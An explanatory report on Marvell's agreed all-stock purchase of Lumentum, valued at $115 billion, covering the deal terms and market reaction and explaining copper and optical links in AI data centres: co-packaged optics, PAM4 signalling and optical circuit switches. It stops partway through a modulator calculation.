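# Marvell's agreement to buy Lumentum for $115 billion

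## The two companies and what they agreed

On 2 November 2026 Marvell Technology, a US designer of chips for data centres, agreed to buy Lumentum Holdings, a US maker of lasers and other optical parts. Marvell would pay entirely in its own shares, issuing 4.5 for each Lumentum share. Marvell and Lumentum (2026) valued Lumentum at $115 billion in a joint statement filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and said they expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2028. A month later Marvell brought its target for completion forward to the end of 2027, Moadel (2026) reported in *Marvell Falls 6% Despite Raised Outlook as Jefferies Cuts Price Target*.

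Marvell and Lumentum sell different parts of the high-speed links that carry data inside and between AI data centres. A large AI system spreads its work over thousands of processors that constantly exchange data, which travels as light through glass fibre except over short distances. Marvell designs the chips that prepare the electrical signal for these links, and Lumentum makes the lasers that supply the light.

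The $115 billion is Lumentum's enterprise value in the deal, which is the value of its shares plus its debt minus its cash. Reuters put the equity value, which counts only the shares, at $102.54 billion, according to *Marvell to buy Nvidia-backed Lumentum in a $115bn all-stock deal* (Dina, 2026). The companies calculated the $115 billion from share prices on 28 October. Marvell's shares have fallen a long way since, so Lumentum's shareholders would now get much less. By early December, 4.5 Marvell shares were worth about $657, down from $1,132, according to *Marvell Market Value Falls $140 Billion, Cutting Lumentum Deal's Implied Value* (EconoTimes, 2026).

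The same caution applies to the deal's ranking. According to Bloomberg data that Dina cites, it was the largest takeover of 2026 by equity value, and the largest ever in technology apart from the merger of the rocket company SpaceX with the AI developer xAI. Scaled down to $657 a share, however, the Reuters figure comes to roughly $60 billion, less than the approximately $69 billion Microsoft paid for the games publisher Activision Blizzard in 2023.

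### Marvell

Marvell, based in Santa Clara, California, designs chips that other firms manufacture. Move the Needle's *Marvell agrees $115 billion Lumentum acquisition to expand AI connectivity* (2026) describes its products as custom computing chips, switches that direct network traffic, and circuitry for fast electrical and optical connections. Marvell develops each custom chip for a single customer, typically a hyperscaler, meaning a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that runs very large data centres. The customer decides what the processor should do, and Marvell provides the engineering and ready-made circuit blocks to turn that plan into a chip a factory can produce. Broadcom is its main rival in this work. Hsiao (2026), in *Marvell pays up for Lumentum, 33 times forward earnings, to match Broadcom*, treats the purchase largely as an answer to Broadcom, which already has its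 own lasers.

Marvell is best known for custom chips, according to MarketWatch's *Lumentum's stock pops as investors cheer a possible sale to Marvell* (2026), but it also has an optical business, most of which it bought. For much of its early history, Marvell mainly supplied controller chips for disk drives. Matt Murphy, who became chief executive in 2016, turned the company towards networks and data centres. In October 2020 Marvell agreed to buy Inphi, another Californian chip designer, for about $10 billion in cash and shares, and completed the purchase in April 2021.

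Inphi's chips went into optical transceivers, the modules that turn electrical signals into light for a fibre and incoming light back into electrical signals. The most important was the digital signal processor (DSP), which encodes outgoing data and corrects distortion in incoming signals. Inphi also sold the small analogue chips that sit between the DSP and the optical parts: drivers, which strengthen the outgoing signal, and amplifiers, which strengthen the faint incoming one. The purchase gave Marvell most of the electronics in an optical link but did not include a laser factory.

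Marvell's revenue grew from $3 billion in fiscal 2021, its last full year without Inphi, to $8.2 billion in fiscal 2026, by Dina's figures. Its fiscal year ends around the end of January. The increase includes Inphi's sales and reflects the surge in spending on AI data centres.

Growth has since sped up. In the third quarter of fiscal 2027, which ended on 31 October 2026, Marvell had revenue of $3.16 billion, 52% more than a year earlier. Moadel attributes $2.65 billion of that, or 84%, to data centres, so Marvell now depends heavily on how long data-centre operators keep building. Net profit fell about 64% to $693 million, but the comparison is misleading because the year-earlier profit included a $1.83 billion gain from selling a business, according to 金融界's *迈威尔科技(MRVL.US)Q3营收超31亿美元创历史新高 数据中心业务收入同比大增75%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results.

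Lumentum would be Marvell's second optical purchase to close within about two years. On 2 February 2026, Marvell (2026) announced that it had completed its takeover of Celestial AI, a start-up that develops optical links that reach the processor. Dina values that deal at $3.5 billion, around a thirtieth of Marvell's November offer for Lumentum.

### Lumentum

Lumentum is based in San Jose, next to Santa Clara. Unlike Marvell, it runs factories. Lumentum says it makes lasers, modules and optical subsystems for data centres, telecoms networks, industrial manufacturing and sensing. It sells some of its lasers to other companies that build transceivers, and it also builds transceivers itself. A newer product is the optical circuit switch (OCS), which redirects light from one fibre to another without converting it to electrical signals. The AI chip maker Nvidia is one of Lumentum's investors.

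Lumentum has experience with indium phosphide (InP) that Marvell cannot easily get elsewhere. InP is a compound semiconductor that, unlike silicon, emits light efficiently, and manufacturers use it to make lasers for fibre links. The factories that make Marvell's silicon chips are not set up to produce these lasers, so a chip designer has to buy them from a specialist company or own such a company.

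Lumentum came out of JDS Uniphase, which sold fibre-optic parts to the builders of telephone and internet networks. JDS Uniphase became one of the most highly valued companies of the late-1990s telecoms boom, then lost nearly all of that value in the crash. In August 2015 it split in two. Its laser and optical-component business became Lumentum, and its network-testing equipment business became Viavi Solutions. Lumentum bought two makers of indium phosphide lasers, Oclaro in 2018 and NeoPhotonics in 2022. In 2023 it bought Cloud Light, which assembled transceivers for data centres.

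Lumentum had much lower sales than Marvell, with revenue of about $1.65 billion in fiscal 2025. Its fiscal year ends in late June (Lumentum, 2026) and doesn't match Marvell's, so on the morning of the announcement Marvell gave preliminary revenue for its third quarter of fiscal 2027 while Lumentum reported its first quarter of fiscal 2027. Lumentum's latest quarterly revenue was up 136.5% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes.

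By the close on Friday 30 October, the last trading day before the announcement, Lumentum's shares had risen 128% since the start of the year, giving the company a market value of about $76 billion. Marvell's market value was $172.2 billion. Dina takes these figures from Bloomberg. They include two days of trading after news of the talks got out, so they don't cleanly measure what investors thought each company was worth on its own.

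### From the first report to the signed agreement

Marvell and Lumentum had been working together publicly since at least the spring of 2025. At the OFC optical communications conference that year, they demonstrated a link in which Marvell's electronics drove a Lumentum part that combined a laser and a modulator, which imprints data on the light, in a single piece of indium phosphide (Lumentum, 2025). The link sent 225 billion symbols a second on one channel. Each symbol carried two bits by using one of four brightness levels, for a total of 450 gigabits a second. In March 2026, the companies jointly demonstrated optical circuit switching for AI systems.

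These demonstrations make it more believable that the two companies' engineers can build things together. They also show that the companies could do so under separate ownership, so compatible parts alone do not justify the purchase.

On Wednesday 28 October 2026, Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Marvell was in advanced talks to buy Lumentum and might announce a deal the following week, though the two sides had not reached a final agreement. Marvell's shares had closed that day at $251.65, nearly three times their price at the start of the year. In after-hours trading they fell 9.3% to $228.31, while Lumentum's rose 13% to $1,040, according to Dow Jones' *Marvell Shares Fall on Report of Talks to Acquire Lumentum* (2026). Two hours later, MarketWatch put Marvell's fall at 8.4% and Lumentum's rise at 8.6%. A buyer's shares often fall on such news, but a drop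 this large suggests that many of Marvell's investors disliked the idea before they had seen any terms.

The companies signed and announced the agreement on the following Monday, after both boards approved it unanimously. Qatalyst Partners led the banks advising Marvell, and Citigroup and Evercore advised Lumentum. The terms use closing prices from 28 October. At Marvell's close of $251.65, the exchange ratio of 4.5 values each Lumentum share at $1,132, the figure in the joint statement and a premium of about 23.9% over Lumentum's own close. Dina gives the reference date as 29 October, but the arithmetic and the SEC filing point to the 28th.

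Marvell's shares fell more than 10% on the announcement and Lumentum's fell 15%, according to Reuters figures in Optics & Photonics News' *Marvell Makes US$115 Billion Bet on Lumentum and AI Optics* (2026). Lumentum's shares dropped again two days later in a wider sell-off of AI stocks. The Information's commentary *Lumentum Sell-Off After Marvell Offer Raises Chance of Alternate Bid* argued that the fall made a competing offer more likely, but it did not report an actual bid. A competing offer is plausible, because Lumentum has itself lost an agreed deal to one. In January 2021 it signed a contract to buy the laser maker Coherent, and within about two months a competitor, II-VI, had outbid it. II-VI later took the Coherent name and remains one of Lumentum's closest rivals.

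EconoTimes' *Marvell Projects $115 Billion Combined Revenue by Fiscal 2031 With Lumentum Deal* (2026) reports that Marvell has since filed a Form S-4, the form US companies use to register shares they plan to issue in a merger. The shareholders of both companies still have to vote on the deal, and regulators in several countries have to approve it.

### Who would run the combined company

Marvell would be in charge, although the headline of the joint statement calls the deal a combination. Murphy would stay on as chairman and chief executive. Three Lumentum directors, including Michael Hurlston, its chief executive since 2025, would join Marvell's seven-member board. If no current director leaves, the newcomers would hold three of ten seats.

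That is slightly less than their shareholders' stake. Marvell and Lumentum expect Lumentum's shareholders to own about 33% of the combined company and Marvell's about 67%. These percentages are fully diluted, meaning they count existing shares plus those that options, stock awards, warrants and convertible securities could create.

The joint statement gives Hurlston a board seat but mentions no executive post for him. It also does not name anyone to run Lumentum's operations after the closing. This matters because Marvell, which does not run its own chip factories, would be taking over laser factories.

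## How AI chips are connected by copper and by light

### Why the processors exchange so much data

AI systems need fast links between processors because a large model does not fit on one. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At two bytes each, the parameters fill 810 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI processor, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and Xu and colleagues count 80% of that as usable, so storing the model takes at least 13 H100s. Training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the system also keeps the values it uses to update each one. That raises the minimum to 102 H100s.

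The amount of computing required sets a much higher minimum number of chips. By the same estimate, training this model in 60 days would take about 18,500 H100s, and Meta reported using more than 16,000. Newer models are larger, such as Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

Processors that share a model must exchange data. One common method, tensor parallelism, divides the arithmetic within each layer. Each processor computes part of the result, and all of them need the combined result before they can continue. Suppose eight processors handle 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) at once. Llama represents each token as 16,384 two-byte numbers, so the processors have 268 megabytes of results to combine. If they pass pieces around a ring, a standard technique, each one sends 2 × (8 − 1) ÷ 8 = 1.75 times that amount, or 470 megabytes. Finishing in two milliseconds takes 235 gigabytes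 (about 1.9 terabits) a second per processor, and finishing in one takes 470 gigabytes (about 3.8 terabits) a second. These time limits are assumptions, but a slower exchange leaves expensive processors idle.

Delay matters as well as the volume of data. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the results for one token come to only 33 kilobytes. But Llama has 126 layers with two exchanges per layer, so each token needs 252 exchanges, one after another. Xu and colleagues allow 10 to 25 milliseconds per token and allot a tenth of that time to the exchanges, which leaves 4 to 10 microseconds for each.

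Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which adds another kind of traffic. Each token goes to a few specialised sub-networks, called experts, often on other processors, and the results then have to come back. Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics*, cite research in which this traffic took up 47% of the time for one pass through the model, even over fast links. They work for Lightmatter, a start-up that sells optical links, so they benefit if the problem looks serious. But the arithmetic for Llama, which does not depend on their work, also suggests that it is serious.

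### The four distances

Engineers group the links by what they connect. The table gives the usual meanings of the names, though Xu and colleagues warn that the industry does not yet use them consistently. The lengths come mainly from *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (2026), a review by Huang, Yuan and colleagues at Hewlett Packard Labs and Texas A&M University, and from *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (2026), by Kohli and Teissier.

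| Link | What it connects | Typical length | Usual technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-in | Chips within one package | Millimetres to a few centimetres | Metal wiring in the package |
| Scale-up | Processors that work as one machine | Under 2 m within a rack, up to about 30 m across racks | Copper within a rack, optical links across racks |
| Scale-out | Such machines within a data centre | 1 m to 2 km, or up to 10 km on a campus | Fibre with plug-in transceivers |
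| Scale-across | Data centres | Tens to thousands of kilometres | Fibre with coherent transceivers |

The coherent transceivers in the last row encode data in the phase and polarisation of light as well as its strength. This lets each fibre carry more data over long distances, but it requires more complex lasers and signal processing.

Scale-up links carry much more data than scale-out links. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that an Nvidia Blackwell-generation processor can send 7.2 terabits a second over its scale-up links and 0.8 over the scale-out network. *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) gives a scale-up figure of 6.4 terabits a second per processor for Meta's MTIA 300 system. The Llama exchange needs 1.9 to 3.8 terabits a second, which scale-up links can carry but the scale-out network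 cannot.

The scale-out network also has too long a delay, which Bernadskiy and colleagues put at 2 to 10 microseconds, compared with 0.1 to 0.25 for scale-up. A single trip could use up the whole 4 to 10 microseconds available for an exchange. System designers therefore want as many processors as possible within reach of scale-up links, which so far have mostly been copper.

### Why copper's reach shrinks

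A lane is a channel that carries data in one direction, over a pair of wires or a beam of light. The fastest lanes in current AI systems carry 200 gigabits a second. Many engineers write 224 for the same generation, because the raw rate includes extra bits for correcting errors.

A faster signal contains higher frequencies, which copper carries poorly. At these frequencies, the current flows mostly in a thin layer at the surface of the wire, which increases resistance, and the insulation absorbs more of the energy. Huang and colleagues also cite interference between neighbouring wires and reflections wherever the signal passes through a connector. The signal arrives weak and spread out, so each symbol overlaps the next. Circuits at both ends can correct some of this distortion, but they use more power as the cable gets longer, and beyond a certain length they cannot recover the data.

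According to Kohli and Teissier, a passive copper cable, one with no electronics in it, reaches just under one metre at 200 gigabits a second. Bernadskiy and colleagues also give about one metre, and expect only tens of centimetres when lane speeds double to 448 gigabits a second. Patel and colleagues give two metres at best. The estimates probably differ because of the quality of the cable and how much loss the chips at each end can tolerate. Either length keeps the processors within one rack or two neighbouring ones. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) puts the practical limit at about 72 to 144 processors.

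Designers can get around the limit in several ways, each with a cost:

- They can put a chip in the cable to regenerate the signal. Kohli and Teissier estimate that this stretches the reach to three metres for an extra 1.1 picojoules per bit. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule, and one picojoule per bit works out at one watt for every terabit a second.
- They can add more lanes, but space runs out. Nvidia's NVL72 rack, which joins 72 processors, already holds more than 5,000 copper cables with a total length of 3.2 kilometres. Stacks of memory also take up most of the edge of a processor's package, where the lanes have to come out.
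- They can send data both ways along the same wires at once. Nvidia does this in its Rubin generation, according to Patel and colleagues, and so doubles the capacity of each wire without a faster signal.

Copper is still the first choice wherever it can reach, because the cable itself draws no power, costs little and rarely fails. According to Bernadskiy and colleagues, Nvidia said in 2024 that plug-in optical transceivers for one rack's scale-up links would have used 20 kilowatts, a sixth of the rack's 120-kilowatt budget. Drew Alduino, Meta's director of optical infrastructure, also regards copper as the standard that optical links have to beat. But he sees copper struggling to connect more than 144 processors and expects groups of more than 256 to need light, according to Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026).

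### One bit's path through an optical link

When data travels between processors across a data hall through plug-in transceivers, each bit starts on one of hundreds of slow parallel wires inside the first processor. A circuit at the edge of the chip merges the signals from these wires into a few fast lanes and sends them over copper to the transceiver, which sits in a socket on the front panel, 15 to 30 centimetres away. Patel and colleagues point out that even this short stretch of copper damages the signal.

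The transceiver's DSP receives the signal first, restores its shape and timing, and converts the bits into a series of voltage levels. The driver strengthens those voltages. Meanwhile, a laser shines a steady beam into the modulator, which lets more or less of the light through as the voltage changes, turning the bits into a pattern of brighter and dimmer light.

One kind of modulator, made of indium phosphide, absorbs more or less light depending on the voltage across it. Another is the microring, a loop of silicon with a radius of 6 to 12 micrometres in the designs that Huang and colleagues compare. The ring lies beside a straight channel that carries the laser light. Light of one wavelength resonates in the ring, and much less of it continues along the channel. Applying a voltage shifts that wavelength slightly, which changes how much of the laser light gets past the ring.

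With silicon photonics, factories can make microrings, light detectors and the channels between them on silicon wafers, using much of the equipment that makes ordinary chips. The technology has taken two decades to reach volume production, and it still needs a separate laser, usually made of indium phosphide. Some short links vary the current through the laser itself instead of using a separate modulator. Kohli and Teissier favour small lasers that work this way, called VCSELs, for scale-up.

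The light then enters the fibre. The kind used with silicon photonics absorbs less than 7% of the light per kilometre. Connectors cause further losses. Common standards for links of up to two kilometres allow for total losses of 4 to 6 decibels, so as little as a quarter of the light may arrive. Light takes about five nanoseconds to travel each metre of fibre. That is negligible for most purposes, but over 30 metres it adds 150 nanoseconds, as much as the whole delay of a typical scale-up link. This limits how far an optical scale-up group can spread out.

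At the far end, a photodetector turns the light into a tiny electric current, and an amplifier turns the current into a usable voltage. A second DSP works out which level the sender transmitted, corrects errors using the extra bits, and passes the data over another stretch of copper to the second processor. A circuit there splits the fast lanes back into slow parallel signals.

### Four-level signalling

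The simplest way to send bits with light is to use two brightness levels, one for 0 and one for 1. Each symbol, meaning each brief period at a steady level, then carries one bit. Most fast links now use four levels, a scheme called PAM4 (four-level pulse amplitude modulation). The four levels stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11, so each symbol carries two bits.

A lane in today's equipment sends about 100 billion symbols a second, each carrying 2 bits, for a speed of about 200 gigabits a second. The link that Marvell and Lumentum showed in 2025 ran at 450 gigabits a second, more than twice as fast. At the same symbol rate, but with two signal levels instead of four, each symbol would have carried only 1 bit and the link would have run at 225 gigabits a second.

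The extra bits make errors more likely, because four levels have to fit into the same range of brightness as two. The gaps between them are a third as wide, so a smaller disturbance can turn one level into another. Kohli and Teissier give a target of fewer than one error in a million bits for PAM4, compared with one in a trillion for two levels. On a 200-gigabit lane, one in a million is still 200,000 wrong bits a second, which error correction has to repair. This is a large part of why fast optical links have needed DSPs.

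Adding more levels makes the problem worse, but laboratories are trying it because faster symbols are also hard to produce. With six levels, a pair of symbols has 36 combinations, enough for the 32 patterns of five bits, so each symbol carries two and a half bits. Researchers have used this scheme to get 400 gigabits a second from a silicon microring at 160 billion symbols a second, according to Kohli and Teissier.

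### Plug-in transceivers and co-packaged optics

Data-centre operators value plug-in transceivers because a technician can pull out a failed one and push in another. The transceivers also follow common standards, so operators can buy them from competing suppliers. Their drawback is that the signal must cross copper between the main chip and the front panel. Driving the signal across the copper takes power, and so does cleaning it up afterwards. Patel and colleagues put the DSP's share at about half the power used by one common 800-gigabit module.

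Co-packaged optics (CPO) moves the modulators, detectors and their circuits into the same package as the switch or processor chip. This shortens the copper path from 15–30 centimetres to tens of millimetres. The signal degrades less over the shorter path, so the link doesn't need a separate DSP, although the main chip still does some signal processing.

The best public measurements come from Meta's tests of Broadcom's Bailly, a switch with co-packaged optics. Patel and colleagues report that an ordinary transceiver used about 15 watts to carry 800 gigabits a second, or 18.8 picojoules per bit. The Bailly's optical parts and laser used about 5.4 watts at the same data rate, or 6.8 picojoules per bit, which is almost two-thirds less.

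This comparison leaves out the circuits in the main chip that drive the link. Two sets of estimates include them, in picojoules per bit:

| Type of link | Kohli and Teissier | Bernadskiy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Passive copper, about 1 m | 5 | About 5 |
| Plug-in transceiver with DSP | 13.5 | 21 |
| Plug-in transceiver without DSP | 10 | 13 |
| Co-packaged optics | About 8 | 12 |

The two columns are based on different lane speeds and modules, and both teams argue for newer designs that would use less energy than the co-packaged optics in the table. But they agree that co-packaging saves about 40% over a complete link, which is less than Meta's figure for the optical parts alone, and that copper uses less energy than either optical option over the distances it can reach. This seems to conflict with a claim by Marvell's Matt Murphy that Celestial AI's optical links are more than twice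 as power-efficient as copper. Lightwave's *Marvell's Celestial AI deal broadens its data center opportunity funnel* quotes the claim but gives no measurements to support it. Celestial's design differs from those in the table, so the claim could be true, but it needs independent testing.

The savings look small for a whole data centre. Patel and colleagues calculate that co-packaged switches would cut the power used by a typical three-layer scale-out network by 23%, but the network uses only 9% of an AI cluster's power, so the cluster saves 2%. Switches with more ports can remove one of the three layers, which raises the cluster's saving to 4%. Total cost falls by 3% to 7%. Savings of that size are worth having at the scale of hundreds of megawatts, but they don't obviously justify replacing a technology that operators know how to repair.

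The argument for co-packaged optics is stronger in scale-up networks, where the alternatives are copper, which cannot reach beyond the rack, and plug-in transceivers, which use too much power and space at several terabits a second per processor. Patel and colleagues therefore expect scale-up to become the main use of co-packaged optics.

#### Heat, lasers and repair

Placing optical parts next to a hot chip causes problems, especially for microrings. Huang and colleagues note that a silicon ring's resonance shifts by 0.08 nanometres for each degree of temperature. An industry specification requires co-packaged optics to work at case temperatures from 15 to 85 °C. Across that range the resonance would drift by 5.6 nanometres, enough that the ring would no longer match the laser's wavelength. Each ring therefore needs a tiny heater and a control circuit to keep it in tune.

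Heat also harms lasers, which are often the first part of an optical link to fail. Most designs keep them outside the package and bring in light through fibre from a replaceable module. In the Nvidia switches that the cloud company Lambda has installed in Quebec, 18 removable light sources serve 144 ports, according to *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches*, a November 2026 company announcement on Photonics Online. If the switch shares the light evenly, each module supplies eight ports. A technician can replace a failed laser, but its failure may interrupt more traffic than that of one plug-in transceiver.

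Faults inside the package are harder to deal with. Patel and colleagues warn that one unrepairable fault in a Bailly switch could take out all 64 of its 800-gigabit ports. To find out how often such faults happen, Meta ran 15 of the switches for the equivalent of about 325 days, or 15 million hours of operation counted port by port. On average, the co-packaged links ran for 2.6 million hours between failures, compared with 0.5 to 1 million for similar plug-in transceivers.

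Those figures are encouraging, but an average of 2.6 million hours between failures over 15 million hours of testing implies only about six failures, so the true average could be much higher or lower. The switches also ran in a laboratory, where dust and temperature changes are easier to control. Converge Digest's *PECC Summit* (2025) reports that Alduino said in October 2025 that Meta had not yet seen a co-packaged failure it could not repair, but that link interruptions matter more to AI training than broken parts do. By March 2026, Meta had passed 50 million hours in a second phase of testing. The early results still favoured co-packaging, but Alduino still treated wide deployment as an open decision.

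Co-packaging also makes manufacturing harder. A factory can test a plug-in transceiver on its own and throw it away if it is faulty, but a faulty co-packaged optical part can ruin a package that contains an expensive switch chip. Optics & Photonics News' *Scaling AI Data Centers with XPO Optics* (2026) makes this point and adds that buyers have to choose their optical configuration earlier. Andreas Bechtolsheim of the switch maker Arista, who co-wrote the article, backs a competing design, but makers of co-packaged parts report similar problems.

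#### Designs in between

Operators also have two less drastic options. Linear pluggable optics keep the plug-in module but remove its DSP, so the main chip does the signal processing. This saves energy, as the table shows, but the module and the main chip must be closely matched. Near-packaged optics put the optical parts close to the main chip on a separate base, so a technician can still detach them. James (2026), in *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground as the industry hedges*, reports that analysts expect near-packaged products to sell in volume until the end of the decade.

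Arista's preferred design, XPO, keeps the plug-in module but makes it denser and cools it with liquid. A standard shelf of 32 plug-in modules handles 51.2 terabits a second, and XPO should fit up to four times as much into the same space. More than 150 organisations have joined the group developing it. If XPO works as planned, it would remove one of the main reasons to move scale-out networks to co-packaged optics soon.

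### Optical circuit switches

The links described so far meet at electrical switches. Each switch converts incoming light into electrical signals, reads the address on each data packet, and sends the packet out through the right port, where another transceiver turns it back into light. An optical circuit switch (OCS) skips these steps.

Google has used such switches for years, and *Mission Apollo* (Urata, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the company's design. Light from an incoming fibre bounces off two tiny mirrors into an outgoing fibre. Both mirrors tilt in two directions, so the switch can connect any of its 136 inputs to any of its 136 outputs. Once the mirrors are in position, data flows as though the two fibres were one. The light loses at most a little over a third of its strength in the switch.

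The optical switch saves power because it doesn't process the data. Holding a mirror in position takes tens of milliwatts, compared with about 15 watts for an 800-gigabit transceiver. Google replaced the top layer of electrical switches in its data-centre networks with optical ones. Each path through that layer now needs only two transceivers, one at each end, instead of four, because an electrical switch needs two of its own. Optical switches also reduce delay, since an electrical switch adds tens or hundreds of nanoseconds at each step. Mirrors reflect light at any data rate, so Google could keep the same switches as its links went from 40 to 400 gigabits a second.

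Because of this simplicity, an OCS cannot route individual packets. Its mirrors reflect light without decoding the bits that contain a packet's address. They also move far too slowly. Commercial switches take 10 to 20 milliseconds to change a connection, according to Urata and colleagues. A typical 1,500-byte packet passes through an 800-gigabit link in 15 nanoseconds, so more than 600,000 such packets could pass in the time it takes to move the mirrors once. *PULSE* (2020) concludes that mirror switches suit steady, long-lasting traffic, and that networks still need electrical switches beside them for short bursts.

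During AI training, the same processors repeatedly exchange large amounts of data in a pattern that engineers know before the run starts, so the switch seldom has to change its connections. *OptINC* (2026) argues that this makes the switching time negligible. Mixture-of-experts traffic is less predictable because each token's route depends on its content.

Google's TPU v4 supercomputer uses both kinds of link to connect 4,096 of the company's own AI processors. Copper connects the 64 processors within each rack, and fibre connects the racks through optical circuit switches. If a rack breaks down, the switches can connect a working one in its place. Optical links cost more than ten times as much as copper ones, which *TPU v4* (2023) gives as a reason for using copper within the rack.

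### How much of this is in use in late 2026

Plug-in transceivers remain the default for scale-out, and co-packaged switches are only starting to arrive. By July 2026, Nvidia had begun shipping its Spectrum-X co-packaged switch to selected partners, and Broadcom was still shipping the Bailly in limited numbers, according to findings from the research firm TrendForce reported in Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*. TrendForce also saw possible shortages of working optical parts, silicon photonics capacity and advanced packaging.

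The largest installation announced so far is probably Lambda's in Quebec, which connects more than 10,000 Nvidia processors. Lambda calls it the first large-scale deployment in the world. In its tests, the co-packaged network moved as much data as one with plug-in transceivers and cut the delay by 3.8% within a rack and by 10.1% across a larger group of machines. The optical parts also ran cooler, at a median of 36 °C instead of 51 °C. The reliability promised in the announcement is up to 15 times higher, but Photonics Online gives no failure counts to support that, and in Meta's longer test, reliability improved by about five times at most. Lambda's installation is also modest for this industry, since Meta alone expected to have 1.3 million processors in 2025.

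Suppliers say the industry is close to mass production but held up by practical problems. *CPO nears mass production* (Tu, 2026) lists precise alignment, repair and the share of parts that work among them. BizLink, a maker of cables and connectors, has started to ship small volumes of co-packaged parts. Its chairman, Roger Liang, says the company has enough production capacity, and that the obstacles are attaching the fibres, removing heat and making whole systems reliable (Tu, 2026, *BizLink's CPO breakthrough hits the hard part*).

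Scale-up networks already use light, mainly through plug-in transceivers. Huawei connects 384 AI processors this way in its CloudMatrix system and accepts higher power consumption in return for a larger machine. Google uses optically switched racks. Both companies plan groups of more than 9,000 processors, according to Kohli and Teissier. Nvidia instead packed more processors into each rack so that copper could still connect them. In January 2026, Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to keep using copper for scale-up into 2027 and 2028.

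Co-packaged scale-up links are at an earlier stage. Photonics Online's *Lightmatter Delivers Open Rack CPO Switch And XPU Scale-Up Server* (2026) describes a switch and a processor tray with such links that Lightmatter showed at a trade event in October 2026, but that is still a long way from running them in a data centre. Celestial AI has an order from a large hyperscaler that plans to put its optical chiplets, small chips that share a package with a larger one, beside both processors and switches. When Marvell agreed to buy Celestial AI in December 2025, Murphy expected meaningful revenue from it to begin in the second half of fiscal 2028. That half starts around August 2027, only a few months before Marvell now hopes to complete its purchase of Lumentum.

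## The technical case for combining the two companies

### Who makes which part

Marvell and Lumentum call their products "highly complementary", and they mostly are. Marvell sells nearly all the electronics in an optical link, and Lumentum sells the lasers. But both companies have also moved into the middle of the link, where the electrical signal becomes light, and their products overlap there.

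The table shows which of the two companies is the main seller of each part. It draws on Marvell's product overview for investors (2026) and Lumentum's investor presentation *LITE 2025 at OFC* (2025).

| Part | Main seller | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Custom AI processors and switch chips | Marvell | |
| DSPs, drivers and receiving amplifiers | Marvell | Mostly from the Inphi purchase |
| Lasers | Lumentum | Indium phosphide and gallium arsenide |
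| Modulators and photodetectors | Both | Marvell mainly on silicon, Lumentum mainly in indium phosphide |
| Silicon photonics chips | Both | |
| Transceivers for use inside data centres | Lumentum | Through Cloud Light |
| Coherent modules for links between data centres | Both | Direct competitors |
| Co-packaged optics | Both | Marvell from the chip side, Lumentum from the laser side |
| Optical circuit switches | Lumentum | |
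| Fibre and connectors | Neither | |
| Factories for advanced silicon chips | Neither | Marvell pays other companies to make its chips |

Marvell's most important gap is in lasers. TrendForce regards Lumentum's indium phosphide lasers as a critical capability that Marvell lacks, according to Semiconductor Today's *Marvell’s acquisition of Lumentum could challenge Broadcom’s market leadership, says TrendForce*.

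The clearest overlap is in coherent modules. Marvell has described a test in which it, Lumentum and Coherent each built an 800-gigabit module with the same Marvell DSP but their own optical parts. The modules exchanged data over 520 kilometres of ordinary fibre, compared with the 120 covered by the usual standard, and still had more than 2 decibels of signal to spare. So Lumentum is already both a customer and a competitor of Marvell.

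### From copper's limits to a merger

Marvell and Lumentum base their case on the limits of copper. As data rates rise, optical links have to move closer to the processor. Engineers then have to design the electrical and optical parts together, which the companies call "extreme co-design". They argue that one company can do this faster than two.

There is good evidence that optical links are moving closer to the processor. 金融界's *迈威尔科技(MRVL.US)千亿美元收购电话会* (2026), a Chinese report of the companies' call with analysts on 2 November, says management described a tenfold rise in bandwidth at each step inwards, from traditional links between data centres to scale-out, then to scale-up, and in future to scale-in. The step from scale-out to scale-up roughly matches Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which have nine times as much scale-up bandwidth as scale-out. On the day of the call, Lumentum also announced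 a second large order for near-packaged and co-packaged optics, from which it expects more than $5 billion in revenue.

The pace of the change is less clear. Murphy told analysts that the move to optical scale-up had already begun and volumes would start to climb in 2027. But Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia, the largest buyer, to keep using copper for scale-up into 2027 and 2028. Matsumoto, in *Marvell Bets Big on Optical (Again)*, pointed out that optical links have long struggled to compete economically with copper, and saw no guarantee yet that AI would change this.

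The case for designing the chips and optical parts together is much stronger for co-packaged optics than for plug-in transceivers. In a plug-in transceiver, common standards fix the signals at the module's edges, and the DSP corrects many of the flaws in the optical parts. A module maker can therefore buy a DSP from one company and a laser from another. Co-packaged optics have no separate DSP, so the circuits in the main chip must compensate for those flaws.

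The shift to co-packaging also gives Marvell a defensive reason to buy Lumentum, though the joint statement doesn't mention it. Co-packaging removes the DSP, Marvell's strongest optical product, but every optical link still needs a light source.

### How the choice of modulator affects the DSP

A simplified calculation shows what co-design involves. Take a transmitter with a Mach–Zehnder modulator, the type in the companies' 2025 demonstration. It splits the laser beam into two paths and uses a voltage to delay the light in one of them relative to the other. If the two beams rejoin in step, the output is bright, and if they rejoin exactly out of step, they cancel. With the modulator set to be dark at zero voltage, the fraction of light that gets through is

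T = sin²(πV ÷ 2Vπ)

where V is the applied voltage and Vπ is the voltage that takes the modulator from fully dark to fully bright.

Four-level signalling works best with evenly spaced light levels of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. But four evenly spaced voltages from 0 to Vπ produce levels of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, because the modulator's response curve is steepest in the middle. Noise then causes more errors in the narrower top and bottom gaps. The DSP can correct this by setting the driver's voltages to 0, 0.39, 0.61 and 1 times Vπ.

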